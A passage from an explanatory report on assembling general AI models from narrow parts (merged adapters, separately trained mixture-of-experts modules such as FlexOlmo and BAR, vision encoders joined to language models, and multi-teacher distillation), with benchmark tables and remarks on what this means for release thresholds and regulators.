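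Adding the new adapter to the mix brought the score to 67.5%. When Liu and colleagues replaced the numbers in the 30 public adapters with random ones, the mix still scored 67.2%, so the public adapters were contributing very little specialist skill. The 13-number adapter similarly works by tuning the strength of fixed, partly random changes. Tuning thousands of coefficients is itself a form of training, and it may account for much of the improvement that researchers credit to old adapters.

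Adapters did help each other when Liu and colleagues trained them in-house on closely related tasks, but the benefit disappeared as the researchers removed the most relevant adapters. Public adapters may still be useful to someone who has no examples of the new task and so cannot train a new adapter, which is the case Dhasade and colleagues tested.

Someone who publishes an adapter for use on its own also has an incentive to train it for longer than is best for merging. In *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025), adapters for an image model merged best after about 128 training steps. Further training made each adapter about 1% more accurate, but cut the merged model's accuracy by 5% to 6% with most merging methods and by over 16% with TIES.

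Results for larger stacks depend heavily on the method. *HydraOpt* (2025) reports that merging five adapters on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with the best earlier method lowered average performance by 13.2%. In *Compress then Merge* (2026), the best earlier method of merging 16 image adapters into one scored 72.45, compared with 71.80 for the unmodified base model, so nearly all the gain from the adapters was lost. The paper's own method did better. *LoRAccord* (2026) merged up to eight adapters and kept accuracy close to that of the separate ones. It adjusts the strength of the merged change until the merged model's outputs on sample inputs match those of each original adapter as closely as possible. This takes minutes and doesn't require correct answers for the sample inputs, but the assembler must have typical inputs for every task.

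### What the base model contributes

Every stack described here ran on a base model that already had broad pretraining, and none turned a weak base into a generally capable model. Llama-7B with both *LoRA Soups* adapters still failed nearly four out of five GSM-Hard problems.

Adapters can also make a strong base model worse. Chen and colleagues trained adapters on two easier levels of a maths test, then tested the combination on the hardest level. A general 1.5-billion-parameter model improved from 5% to 10%, but a 7-billion-parameter maths model fell from 68% to 34%. The researchers think the adapters, trained on solutions in ordinary language, suppressed the maths model's tendency to solve problems with code.

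Most of these experiments used models that are small by current standards, and stacks may do more on larger ones. Morris and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer trained parameters to get within 5% of the performance of full fine-tuning. If that continues, it will become even harder to tell from an adapter file what the adapter can do. A regulator would learn little from testing an adapter without also specifying the base model, and if a strong base model is already public, most of the capability is available without the adapter.

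## Can expert modules trained apart be assembled into one model?

An expert module is much larger than an adapter because it is a full copy of part of a model, retrained on one subject. Each copy keeps its own weights, so the changes don't cancel out as they can in a merge. In the most detailed experiment so far, the assembled model kept nearly all of what its expert modules had learned. Keeping every copy makes the model larger, and assembly works best when all the modules come from the same starting model.

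### Inside a mixture-of-experts layer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. In each layer, an attention block updates each token's list with information from other tokens, and then a feed-forward block transforms each list separately.

A mixture-of-experts layer has several feed-forward blocks, called experts, in place of one. It also has a router, which is a small grid of weights with one row for each expert. Multiplying the grid by a token's list x gives every expert a score. The layer runs only the k experts with the highest scores and adds up their outputs:

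y = Σ g<sub>i</sub> E<sub>i</sub>(x), summed over the top k experts,

where E<sub>i</sub>(x) is the output of expert i, and the weights g<sub>i</sub> come from the softmax function, which converts scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. Suppose three experts score 2, 1 and −1 for some token, and k is 2. The layer skips the third expert and gives the others weights of 0.73 and 0.27. The next token may go to different experts, and the same token may go to different experts in the next layer.

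This saves computation but not memory, since the router could select any of the experts for the next token.

### Placing separately trained blocks side by side

Developers usually train the experts and the router together. In *Branch-Train-MiX*, Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024) showed that the experts could come from separate training runs. They made three copies of Meta's Llama-2 7B and trained one on maths, one on code and one on Wikipedia. In each layer, they used the feed-forward blocks of the three specialists and the original model as the experts. They averaged all the other weights, including the attention blocks, and added a new router. Finally, they trained the combined model on 80 billion tokens drawn from all the specialists' data.

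The average score rose from 40.7 for the original model to 47.9, compared with 44.5 for an ordinary model trained on the same data. The final stage took 23% of the computing time. Freezing the experts during a shorter version of this stage made almost no difference to the results, so the stage mostly taught the parts to work together. Without a penalty for uneven use of the experts, the router rarely used the code expert, and the score on one coding test was 19.5 instead of 27.4.

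The final stage also requires data from every specialist's field, which someone who has only downloaded the weights may not have. Newer assembled models often still need such data. *FPMoE* (2026) describes joining three models, each trained on a different programming language, with a randomly initialized router that is then trained on the combined data.

### FlexOlmo: training each expert beside a common anchor

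Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FLEXOLMO*, removed the need for joint training. They wanted organisations with private data, such as hospitals, to be able to contribute to a shared model without handing the data over. The method has five steps:

1. Every data owner downloads the same public model. In the experiments it had 7 billion parameters and had trained on a trillion tokens.
2. The owner copies the model's feed-forward blocks and places the copies beside the originals, which makes a two-expert model.
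3. The owner trains the copies on private data, along with one new row of the router. The original blocks, the attention blocks and the public expert's router row stay frozen.
4. The owner hands over the trained blocks and the router row.
5. The assembler places everyone's blocks beside the public ones and stacks the router rows into one grid.

Each new expert trains alongside the same frozen public expert, which leaves the new experts roughly compatible with each other. Each router row starts as an average representation of the owner's documents, so different rows respond to different subjects. But during training, each new expert has competed for tokens only with the public one, so Shi and colleagues subtract a little from every new expert's score to keep the router from selecting the new experts too often.

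Adding experts for maths, code and educational text raised the public model's average score from 36.9 to 46.7 without any joint training. Tuning the router on public text that resembled the private data raised the score to 47.8. When Shi and colleagues trained the experts without the anchor, the assembled model scored only 38.8. An ordinary mixture-of-experts model trained on all the data together scored 46.3 with the same amount of computing and 51.5 with twice as much.

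A larger version with eight experts, including the public one, scored 52.4, up from 42.4. It had 37 billion weights and used 20 billion of them for each token. The paper's headline figure is an average relative gain of 41%. This is hard to reconcile with its tables, where the average score rises by 30% with four experts and 24% with eight.

The gains were largest in subjects where the public model was very weak. The maths score rose from 8.2 to 48.5 and the code score from 1.1 to 17.2, while the score on nine general multiple-choice tests rose only from 68.7 to 70.8. Still, every specialist did worse than the public model on those nine tests, so the assembled model did more than send each question to the best specialist.

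### BAR: assembling fully trained specialists

FlexOlmo's experts learned only by predicting text. Finished models also go through post-training, which teaches them to follow instructions and use tools. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues, 2026) extended FlexOlmo's approach to this stage with a method called BAR (Branch-Adapt-Route). The researchers work at the Allen Institute for AI, the University of Washington and the University of California, Berkeley.

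The researchers started from a general chat model with 7 billion parameters and trained four experts beside a frozen copy of its feed-forward blocks. The maths and code experts went through mid-training (further training on large amounts of specialised text), fine-tuning on example answers, and then reinforcement learning. The tool use and safety experts had only the fine-tuning. Tool use means writing correct calls to other software, and safety means refusing harmful requests without refusing harmless ones.

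FlexOlmo's rule of freezing everything except the new blocks failed in post-training. The tool-use expert had to learn new special tokens, and it scored 20.3 with the model's input and output layers frozen but 46.4 when they could change. Reinforcement learning in maths made no progress until the rest of the shared weights, including attention, could change too. Each expert therefore ended up with slightly different shared weights, which the team averaged. They then trained only the router, on 5% of the fine-tuning data, sampled from every field.

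| Model | Maths | Code | Tool use | Safety | Knowledge | Reasoning | Chat | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 23.6 | 11.8 | 25.3 | 51.3 | 28.5 | 29.8 | 48.9 | 31.3 |
| With maths expert | 55.8 | 22.1 | 19.8 | 75.4 | 29.0 | 30.8 | 42.5 | 39.3 |
| With code expert | 26.9 | 50.4 | 19.8 | 75.3 | 28.5 | 29.2 | 41.0 | 38.8 |
| With tool-use expert | 21.8 | 16.9 | 46.4 | 79.1 | 28.5 | 28.7 | 39.3 | 37.2 |
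| With safety expert | 22.4 | 15.7 | 21.1 | 94.6 | 28.7 | 28.8 | 38.1 | 35.6 |
| All five experts | 56.2 | 49.9 | 45.6 | 94.0 | 28.4 | 30.8 | 38.7 | 49.1 |
| Retrained, post-training only | 48.7 | 43.6 | 45.3 | 92.8 | 28.6 | 31.3 | 43.9 | 47.8 |
| Retrained, with mid-training | 55.9 | 59.6 | 45.9 | 90.4 | 27.0 | 31.8 | 43.2 | 50.5 |

The five experts are the four new ones and the frozen original. Together they beat an ordinary model retrained on all the new post-training data, and came close to one retrained on the mid-training data as well. Averaging the weights of separately trained specialists scored 36.9 when the specialists had skipped mid-training but only 6.5 when they had gone through it, probably because mid-training had moved their weights too far apart. A Branch-Train-MiX assembly, whose specialists trained without the frozen original as an anchor, scored 46.7, so the anchor helped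 but was not essential here.

In each specialist's own field, the assembled model kept at least 96% of the specialist's gain over the starting model. T-Tech's carefully planned merge kept between 30% and all of the gain, depending on the test. Any release threshold between 39.3 and 49.1 on the overall score would allow all the single-expert models and block only their combination.

However, the overall score exaggerates the model's gain in capability, because about a third of the increase comes from safety, one of the seven categories in the average. Without safety, the average is 28.0 for the starting model, 33.3 for the best single-expert model and 41.6 for the full assembly. That is still a clear gain, but it comes entirely from maths, code and tool use. Knowledge went from 28.5 to 28.4 and reasoning from 29.8 to 30.8, which weakens the case that assembly creates general ability. Chat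 fell by about 10 points, but it had already fallen by 6 to 11 points in the single-expert models, so assembly was probably not the main cause.

An assembler could also leave out the safety expert. With only the other three new experts, the model scored 74.9 on safety instead of 94.0, while its scores on maths, code and tool use stayed within two points of the full assembly's. A developer who puts much of a model's safety training in a separate module therefore makes that training easy to omit.

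Experts can be just as easy to replace. When Morrison and colleagues swapped an older code expert for a newer one, the assembled model's code score rose from 33.4 to 49.9, and no other category changed by more than two points. A regulator who had approved the first assembly would need to test the model again after the new expert came out, even though the other modules had not changed.

The assembled model takes a lot of compute to run. It scored 48.2 with four of its five experts active for each token but only 36.8 with three, and with three its maths score fell below the starting model's. Keeping four experts active loses most of the compute that a mixture of experts usually saves.

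BAR also uses planned components. One team designed all the experts and mixed general instruction data into each one's fine-tuning. Without that data, an early version of the maths expert scored 25.8 overall instead of 36.8. The team also had samples from every field for training the router. All the experts depend on the same frozen model, and replacing it with a better one currently means retraining them all.

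### Routers trained without the experts' data

Publishers who don't know of each other will not pool their data, and two papers from 2026 examine what goes wrong when the router has no pooled data.

Singha, Biondi and colleagues (2026), in *DISTMOE*, studied models that answer questions about images. They point out that in FlexOlmo each router row learns only to compare its own expert with the public one, so scores from different owners are not on a common scale. The experts' outputs can also differ in size. If h is the public expert's output and Δ<sub>m</sub> is the difference between expert m's output and h, the layer produces

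y = h + Σ α<sub>m</sub>Δ<sub>m</sub>,

where α<sub>m</sub> is the weight from the router. Suppose two experts each have a weight of 0.3, but one differs from the public expert by 1 unit and the other by 5. They shift the result by 0.3 and 1.5 units, so the second has far more influence even if it is no more relevant.

Combining expert modules trained apart can weaken skills the model already had. In a FlexOlmo-style assembly built on the 2.7-billion-parameter model Phi, scores on a broad test of questions about images rose from 42.9 to 70.0. But scores fell from 80.5 to 75.0 on a test of whether objects appear in an image, and from 69.3 to 62.8 on science questions.

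To fix this, Singha and colleagues have each owner adjust the size of the expert's outputs and retrain its part of the router, using the owner's own data and a small public set. This brought the score on the object test back to 80.5 and raised the score on science questions to 66.3. On a smaller model the benefits were slight, with the broad image test score rising from 70.0 to 70.3. Training the router on samples pooled from all the owners reached 72.4, so access to the experts' data still helped more than the adjustment.

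*MetaMoE* (Jiang, Chen and Pan, 2026) examines the public text or images that can replace private data when assembling a model. FlexOlmo picks the public examples most similar to each owner's data, but these tend to be near-copies of each other and cover only part of the subject. The experts were also not trained on these examples, so they may behave unusually on the inputs used to train the router. MetaMoE selects more varied examples, includes them in each expert's training, and gives the router the whole passage as well as the current token.

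On three common-sense tests with Llama 3.1 8B, FlexOlmo averaged 77.5% and MetaMoE 81.6%, about the same as a model trained on the pooled private data. Plain weight averaging beat FlexOlmo with 80.5%. But for image classifiers specialising in pets, flowers and satellite photographs, averaging scored 74.2% and FlexOlmo 92.9%. Averaging also collapsed in the BAR experiment. Together, these results suggest that a router is worth adding mainly when the specialists have diverged widely.

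MetaMoE's remedy, like DistMoE's, requires the experts' owners to cooperate before assembly, so it is of little use to someone combining finished modules from strangers. But that person can often guess what a module was for and find suitable data. Public maths problems would probably be suitable for a maths expert, and BAR's small router sample suggests that few would be needed.

### What the parts need to have in common

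The modules have to match in architecture. Each feed-forward block must accept and return lists of the same length, and the models must have the same number of layers, or the blocks will not fit without extra connecting parts.

Matching architecture is not enough if the models were pretrained differently. In *Symphony-MoE*, Wang, Peng and Yu (2025) combined four 1.5-billion-parameter specialists made from three differently pretrained Qwen-family models. A Branch-Train-MiX assembly averaged 33.9, well below the general specialist's 41.0 on its own. When they reordered the neurons to match across models, as in merging, and then trained the assembly, it reached 44.1. A common anchor is therefore the easy way to make modules compatible, but an assembler with data and some computing power may manage without one. Nobody appears to have shown this for large models.

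The router also has to learn from data, at least in part. Kumaresan (2026) tested this in *KALAVAI* on small models, mixing the predictions of whole specialists instead of their feed-forward blocks. Giving every specialist equal weight made the average prediction error 1.2% higher than the best specialist's, while a router trained for just 500 steps made it 7.7% lower. The benefit was generally larger when the specialists had moved further from their shared starting point, whereas weight averaging works better when they stay closer to it.

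A developer who deliberately splits one model can meet all these conditions from the start. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, pretrained a 14-billion-parameter model so that parts of it would work alone. During training, all tokens in a document had to use experts from one limited pool, and the experts gradually specialized by subject. Keeping only the most relevant quarter of the experts for a subject lowered accuracy by about 1 percentage point, and keeping an eighth lowered it by about 3. An ordinary mixture-of-experts model lost 10 and 15 points with the same cuts. One worked example was enough to identify which experts to keep.

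This method was meant to save memory, but a developer could also use it to publish a general model as a set of subject models. Each would presumably look narrow in a test across many subjects. If the set included every expert and the weights were unchanged, recombining the subject models would restore the original model exactly, without a new router or further training.

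## How easily can an open vision encoder be joined to an open language model?

A vision encoder and a language model need almost nothing in common, because a small connector translates between them. Unlike expert modules, which have to match the model they join, they can come from different developers, differ in size and design, and be trained on different kinds of data. In *InternVL3.5*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) at Shanghai AI Laboratory connected a vision encoder to OpenAI's text-only gpt-oss in the same month that OpenAI released it. The computing for a basic system costs a few hundred dollars, though a good system costs far more.

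### From picture to language model input

LLaVA is an early and simple example, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning*. They joined Vicuna, an open chat model descended from Meta's LLaMA, to the image encoder from OpenAI's CLIP, which had learned to match pictures with captions. An image goes through four steps:

1. The encoder cuts the picture into square patches 14 pixels wide. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels gives 16 × 16 = 256 patches.
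2. The encoder turns each patch into a list of 1,024 numbers, which also reflects the rest of the picture.
3. The connector multiplies each list by a grid of weights. The result is as long as the lists that the language model uses for words, which is 4,096 numbers in a typical model with 7 billion weights.
4. The language model receives these 256 lists alongside the tokens of the user's question, and writes its answer in the usual way.

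The third step is H = WZ, where Z stands for the encoder's lists, W for the connector's weights and H for the lists that enter the language model. W has 1,024 × 4,096 weights, or about 4.2 million, which is 0.06% of a 7-billion-weight model. Newer connectors often have two layers. A two-layer connector with an inner width of 4,096 has about 21 million weights, or 0.3% of the same model.

### Training the connector

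Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA in two stages. In the first, they trained only the connector, using 595,000 pictures with captions. They adjusted it to help the language model produce each caption from the converted picture. In the second, they trained the connector and the language model together on 158,000 examples of instructions about pictures, with answers. They left the encoder unchanged in both stages.

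GPT-4 wrote LLaVA's training instructions and answers without access to the images. Liu and colleagues gave it captions and object coordinates, and it produced conversations, detailed descriptions and questions that required reasoning. LLaVA was therefore partly distilled from a closed model.

The second stage can train only the connector. *Multimodal Foundation Models* (2023), a survey, reports that this was enough for LLaVA's chat demonstration, though it took longer. Training only the connector leaves the language model's weights unchanged, so its answers to plain text stay the same.

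*From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), a tutorial, credits most of LLaVA's ability to its instruction data rather than its architecture. That data is now easy to get. *ViCA* (2026) still uses the public training sets from LLaVA's second version, which contain 558,000 captioned pictures and 665,000 instruction examples.

### Adding cross-attention layers instead

DeepMind's Flamingo, from 2022, used a different design. Its developers kept the picture out of the language model's input and inserted new layers between the existing ones. In these cross-attention layers, the text tokens take in information from the picture instead of from each other. If x is a text token's list and V is the set of lists for the picture, the new layer's attention step produces

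x + tanh(α) · CrossAttention(x, V),

where α is a trained number that starts at zero. Since tanh(0) = 0, the new step has no effect at first, and the language model works as it did before. Training then gradually increases the picture's influence.

Meta used cross-attention for Llama 3.2 Vision in 2024. The model card for *Llama 3.2 11B Vision* describes a separately trained vision adapter on top of the text-only Llama 3.1. This adapter is much larger than a low-rank adapter. The whole model has 10.6 billion weights, about 2.6 billion more than the text model alone. The implementation in PyTorch, a machine-learning library, inserts cross-attention layers at regular intervals among the text layers.

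With this design, large pictures do not fill up the language model's input. According to the settings PyTorch gives for the 11-billion-weight model, the encoder accepts up to four tiles of 560 by 560 pixels. With patches 14 pixels wide, four tiles contain 6,400 patches, and in LLaVA's design each patch would take up a place in the input. InternVL3.5 keeps LLaVA's general design but compresses each tile from 1,024 lists to 256, which reduces the problem.

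### What it costs

The table assumes a rental price of $2 per GPU hour for every system. It leaves out the cost of preparing data, of failed attempts, and of making the original encoder and language model.

| System | Training examples | GPU hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA (2023) | 753,000 | up to 112 | $220 |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision (2024) | 6 billion | 246,000 | $490,000 |
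| Llama 3.2 90B Vision (2024) | 6 billion | 1.78 million | $3.6 million |
| InternVL3.5 8B (2025) | 172 million | about 19,000 | $39,000 |

The InternVL3.5 figure is a rough estimate because Wang and colleagues give about 5,800 GPU hours for reinforcement learning but no total for the earlier stages, in which they trained the model on about 380 billion tokens of text and images. The usual rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token gives 1.9 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP for 8.5 billion weights, or about 13,000 GPU hours on Nvidia H100s running at 40% of their top speed. The FLOP total is 0.2% of the 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP threshold in Anthropic's proposed framework.

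The extra spending went mainly toward better quality. When Liu and colleagues gave LLaVA a picture of a rocking chair and asked whether the chair was made of wood or silk, it answered silk. But an assembler can add a basic ability to describe pictures for less than the price of a laptop.

### Language models that other people gave vision

LLaVA's developers added vision to another group's text-only model. Earlier versions of InternVL did the same with language models from several developers. *Expanding Performance Boundaries of Open-Source Multimodal Models* (2024) lists InternLM 2, Qwen 2, Phi 3, Yi and Llama 3 among these models.

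An open language model can be joined to a vision encoder within weeks of its release. NVIDIA's *GPT OSS 20B Overview* (2025) dates the smaller gpt-oss model's release to 5 August 2025 and lists text as its only input. Before the end of that month, Wang and colleagues had described a version joined to InternViT-300M, an encoder with 0.3 billion weights, about 1.4% of the combined model's total.

The combined model scored 72.6% on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with pictures and diagrams. OpenAI's closed GPT-5 scored 81.8%, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released six months earlier, scored 75.0%. Across seven tests of visual reasoning and maths, the combined model averaged 56.0, slightly above Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 53.9 but far below GPT-5's 74.1.

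gpt-oss was not the best language model to join to a vision encoder. In *Well Formed Ill Grounded*, Chou, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared it on MMMU with an InternVL3.5 model built on Qwen3-30B and concluded that gpt-oss fell short. Wang and colleagues' own results also favour the Qwen3 version, which scored 75.6%.

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tested a maliciously fine-tuned version of it. It was also foreseeable that someone would add vision to the model, because suitable encoders were already public. OpenAI therefore had both components available to test together, whereas the first of two unconnected publishers to release a component would not yet have the other one.

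Some people have moved vision layers between language models without any training. In December 2024, Meta released Llama 3.3, a text-only model with 70 billion weights. The same month, a Hugging Face user, gghfez, made *Llama-3.3-90B-Vision-merged* by replacing all the text layers in Llama 3.2 90B Vision with those of Llama 3.3. According to gghfez, the text layers in Llama 3.2 90B Vision were identical to those of Llama 3.1 70B, which is closely related to Llama 3.3. That would explain why the vision layers could still work after the swap.

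Another user, grimulkan, lists two combinations of Llama 3.2 Vision with Hermes 3, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1. The combinations' names suggest that they use a variant of Hermes 3 with its refusals removed. There is little evidence that such transfers work well. gghfez wrote that the new model was "working as expected", but gave no benchmark scores and asked readers to suggest a test. If the transfers do work, anyone can copy files to give a related model the vision layers that took Meta 1.78 million GPU hours to train.

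### What the combined model gains and loses

Wang and colleagues started seven of their models from the same small encoder, so we can compare the language models' contributions. The last column averages the same seven tests of visual reasoning and maths.

| Language model | MMMU | Visual reasoning average |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 44.2 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 59.0 | 50.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 66.6 | 57.4 |
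| Qwen3-8B | 73.4 | 60.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 73.3 | 62.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 72.6 | 56.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 75.6 | 59.0 |

The encoder makes these scores possible, but the language model largely determines how high they are. The comparison is imperfect because the first stage of training changed all the weights, including the encoder's.

Vision also lets a language model use software through its screen. In a test called ScreenSpot, the gpt-oss version found the right button or other item on the screen 85.5% of the time. But this was evidently only a small part of operating a computer, because the same model completed only 11% of the tasks in WindowsAgentArena, which are done on a Windows computer.

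Training a language model on pictures can damage its existing knowledge. Comparisons of early systems with their original language models gave mixed results. Wang and colleagues report that the InternVL3.5 model built on Qwen3-8B averaged 77.8 over 16 text tests, compared with 74.6 for Qwen3-8B itself. They attribute the improvement to the large amount of text in the training data and to their reinforcement learning.

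About two points of that gain come from a single maths test, MATH, on which the score rose from 60.8 to 93.3. The lower score is hard to believe for a finished model that scores 76.0 on AIME 2024, a much harder competition, so the table may use base models for some tests and finished models for others. Some of the models also seem to have lost knowledge. Scores on NaturalQuestions, a test of factual recall, fell for all six models built on a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights or more, including a drop from 54.8 to 50.4 for the largest. There is no matching comparison for gpt-oss.

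An assembler can also merge a text-only reasoning model into a system that already has vision. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bring Reason to Vision*, left the encoder and connector alone and merged only the language models, using task vectors:

θ<sub>merged</sub> = θ<sub>base</sub> + 0.9 τ<sub>vision</sub> + 0.1 τ<sub>maths</sub>.

Here τ<sub>vision</sub> is the task vector from vision training, and τ<sub>maths</sub> is the one from a maths model with the same base. Merging a maths model called Dart into a newer LLaVA with 8 billion weights raised the score for maths questions on MathVista from 25.4 to 28.9, but lowered the score for general questions about pictures from 51.7 to 48.7. On another test, the gain was 4.8 points when most of the information was in the text but only 1.4 points when the whole question was in the picture. The merge seems to have improved the model's reasoning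 much more than its ability to read images.

Such merges help consistently across maths tests only for some models. Chen and colleagues describe the gains as consistent, but all five merges they tried with another model, Idefics2, lowered its score on the MathVision test. *FRISM* (2026) describes a trade-off between vision and reasoning, and notes that earlier merges remained well behind vision models trained directly for reasoning. That training can take fairly little compute. In InternVL3.5, 5,800 GPU hours of reinforcement learning raised the 8-billion-weight model's visual reasoning average from 53.6 to 60.3.

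### Is an encoder a narrow model?

Attaching a vision encoder to a general model lets the model take images as input, which opens up tasks such as reading diagrams and using a computer screen. Under most release rules, though, the encoder itself would look narrow. It is small, writes no text and takes no actions, so it would have at most one strong property on the Future of Life Institute's count. The EU's criterion for a general-purpose model depends partly on what the model can generate, so it would probably exclude the encoder too.

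As with an adapter, testing the encoder alone would reveal little about this effect. In Wang and colleagues' results, systems that started with the same encoder averaged from 33.8 to 62.0 on visual reasoning. A regulator would need to attach the encoder to a strong open language model and test the two together. The same applies when a developer distils several encoders into one before publishing it.

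Restricting connectors would achieve little, since the first stage of LLaVA's training took at most 32 GPU hours. Restricting new encoders would have a limited effect because good ones are already public. The publisher of a language model can better anticipate the combination, because it can attach a public encoder to the model and test the result before release. A LLaVA-style test would take little compute, but it could badly underestimate what a group with InternVL's data and budget would achieve a few weeks later.

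## Can several narrow models teach one general model?

Distillation, the last of the four routes, trains a student on its teachers' outputs instead of using their weights, so the teachers don't have to be compatible with each other as merged models or expert modules do. Several developers now use distillation to combine specialist language models, and the student usually comes close to each specialist in its field. However, nearly all of these specialists were versions of one general model, so they are weak evidence about truly narrow teachers.

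### Matching a teacher's probabilities

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and then picks one. Ordinary training text shows only which token came next, while a teacher model's probabilities also show which other tokens would have been reasonable.

Let T(v) and S(v) be the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token v. The standard loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

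KL(T ‖ S) = Σ T(v) log(T(v) / S(v)), summed over all tokens v,

which is zero when the two models agree exactly and grows as they move apart.

In the simplest kind of distillation, the teacher writes answers and the student trains on them. But the student later has to write its own answers. One unusual word early on can lead it into a passage unlike anything the teacher wrote, and it has had no practice at continuing from there. On-policy distillation avoids this by training the student on its own writing:

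1. The student writes an answer to a prompt.
2. The teacher reads the answer and calculates, for each position, the probabilities it would have given to the next token.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's at every position.

The loss is usually the reverse divergence, KL(S ‖ T), which mainly penalises the student for favouring tokens that have low probability under the teacher.

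With several teachers, each prompt has a label for its domain, and only that domain's teacher scores the answer. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, use a loss of this form:

L = average of KL(S ‖ T<sub>d(x)</sub>) over all prompts x and all positions in the answers,

where d(x) is the domain of prompt x.

Suppose a student has a maths teacher and a coding teacher, and a prompt asks how many numbers from 1 to 100 are multiples of 7. The student could divide 100 by 7, write a program, or list the multiples. The table gives invented probabilities for the first word of the answer. The last column is log(T/S) for the maths teacher.

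| First word | Student | Maths teacher | Coding teacher | Maths teacher's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Divide" | 30% | 80% | 10% | +0.98 |
| "Write" | 50% | 10% | 85% | −1.61 |
| "List" | 20% | 10% | 5% | −0.69 |

The prompt has a maths label, so training pulls the student toward 80%, 10% and 10%. If the student begins with "Write", the score of −1.61 makes that word less likely next time. The coding teacher would have made it more likely, but it has no influence on this prompt. If both teachers scored the prompt with equal weight, the loss would be lowest at about 44%, 45% and 11%, which matches neither teacher.

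### Specialists in commercial models

The Chinese developer DeepSeek has used both kinds of distillation. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes training separate specialists for six fields, including maths, programming and web search, which then wrote training data for the final model. That model performed "only marginally below" the specialists, and further reinforcement learning closed the gap. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the company's next model, for which it switched to on-policy distillation from more than ten teachers, partly to avoid the losses that often come with merging weights. *Motif 3* (2026) describes on-policy distillation from seven specialists.

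The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (Xiaomi, 2026) gives detailed scores for a model with 309 billion weights. The table shows some of them, along with the instruction-following scores that Ma and colleagues report for the same model.

| Test | Student before | Best teacher | Student after | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (AIME 2025) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 | 104% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 | 112% |
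| Fixing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 | 88% |
| Following instructions (IFBench) | 55.4 | 68.9 | 66.7 | 84% |
| Searching the web (BrowseComp) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 | 32% |

The student slightly outperformed its teachers in maths and programming, but distillation may not be the only cause. By default, Xiaomi's method adds a reward for successful answers to the teacher's scores, so the student could also learn from its own results. Retention was generally high, but web search was a clear exception. The score for creative writing, for which the student had no specialist teacher, fell from 90.1 to 86.2.

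### Distillation compared with merging

Three studies from 2026 compared distillation with merging, using the same specialists for both. Ma and colleagues combined specialists in maths, instruction following and software engineering into a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Gao, Chi and colleagues, in *Open-MOPD*, combined specialists in maths, code and instruction following into a 3-billion-parameter model. Chang, Wu and colleagues, in *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes*, combined five specialists in tasks involving images. The table shows how much of the specialists' gain over the starting model each method kept.

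| Study | Averaging weights | Task arithmetic | Best distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | 33% | 86% | 94% |
| Gao and colleagues | 33% | 72% | 83% |
| Chang and colleagues | 74% | 81% | 91% |

Distillation scored highest each time, but beat task arithmetic by only 8 to 11 percentage points. All these results except the two weakest averages exceed the 57% that the merged model in the earlier ten-subject example needed to cross its threshold.

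Distillation can also do worse than merging if the developer sets it up badly. Gao and colleagues' first, plain version kept only 36% of the gain. Its loss counted every token equally, and answers to maths and code problems were far longer than other answers. Instruction following made up 20% of the prompts but only 1% of the tokens, so it had little influence on training. Rebalancing the fields and updating the scores more often produced most of the improvement to 83%.

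Merging and distillation also work well together. Chang and colleagues distilled the five specialists into the original base model, and a short run kept 66% of the gain. When they instead used the average of the specialists as the student, a run of the same length kept 91%.

*Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that specialists with a shared base may not need the training step. For a single layer, the weights that best match every teacher's outputs can be found exactly by solving a least-squares problem. The assembler only has to run each teacher on a few hundred of its own answers.

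### Teachers that don't share a base model

Distillation matters most for a release rule when the teachers are too different to merge. A student that trains on written answers needs only text from its teachers. Ma and colleagues used answers from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b early in training to teach their Qwen3 student to follow instructions, and LLaVA learned similarly from GPT-4. Protecting weights against merging does not prevent this kind of distillation, because no teacher weights end up in the student.

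On-policy distillation is more demanding because the assembler has to read the teacher's probabilities, which is always possible with open weights but often not with a closed model. The simplest form also requires teacher and student to share a vocabulary. Even then, a teacher that writes very differently from the student can make the student worse. When Ma and colleagues replaced their maths teacher with the stronger Qwen3-235B, which they had not trained from the student, distillation lowered the student's score on one maths competition from 54.5 to 51.6. With another version of the loss, training collapsed and the score was 0.4.

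An outside teacher does not always cause problems. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, distilled Qwen3-32B into Qwen3-8B, and the student reached 99% of the teacher's score on the easier maths tests, perhaps because the two models already wrote in more similar ways. Chang and colleagues mention another remedy for teachers from separate projects, which is to fine-tune the student briefly before on-policy distillation.

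The clearest case of unrelated teachers comes from vision. NVIDIA's RADIO models are image encoders distilled from several other encoders. *C-RADIOv4 (Tech Report)* (Ranzinger, Heinrich and colleagues, 2026) uses three open teachers with different purposes. SigLIP2 matches pictures with text, DINOv3 describes the contents of each part of a picture, and SAM3 outlines objects.

Encoders output lists of numbers instead of probabilities, and each teacher's lists have their own length and meaning. The student therefore has a small extra layer for each teacher, called a head, which converts the student's lists into that teacher's format. *RADIO1D* (2026) gives the total loss as

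L = Σ λ<sub>t</sub> L<sub>t</sub>,

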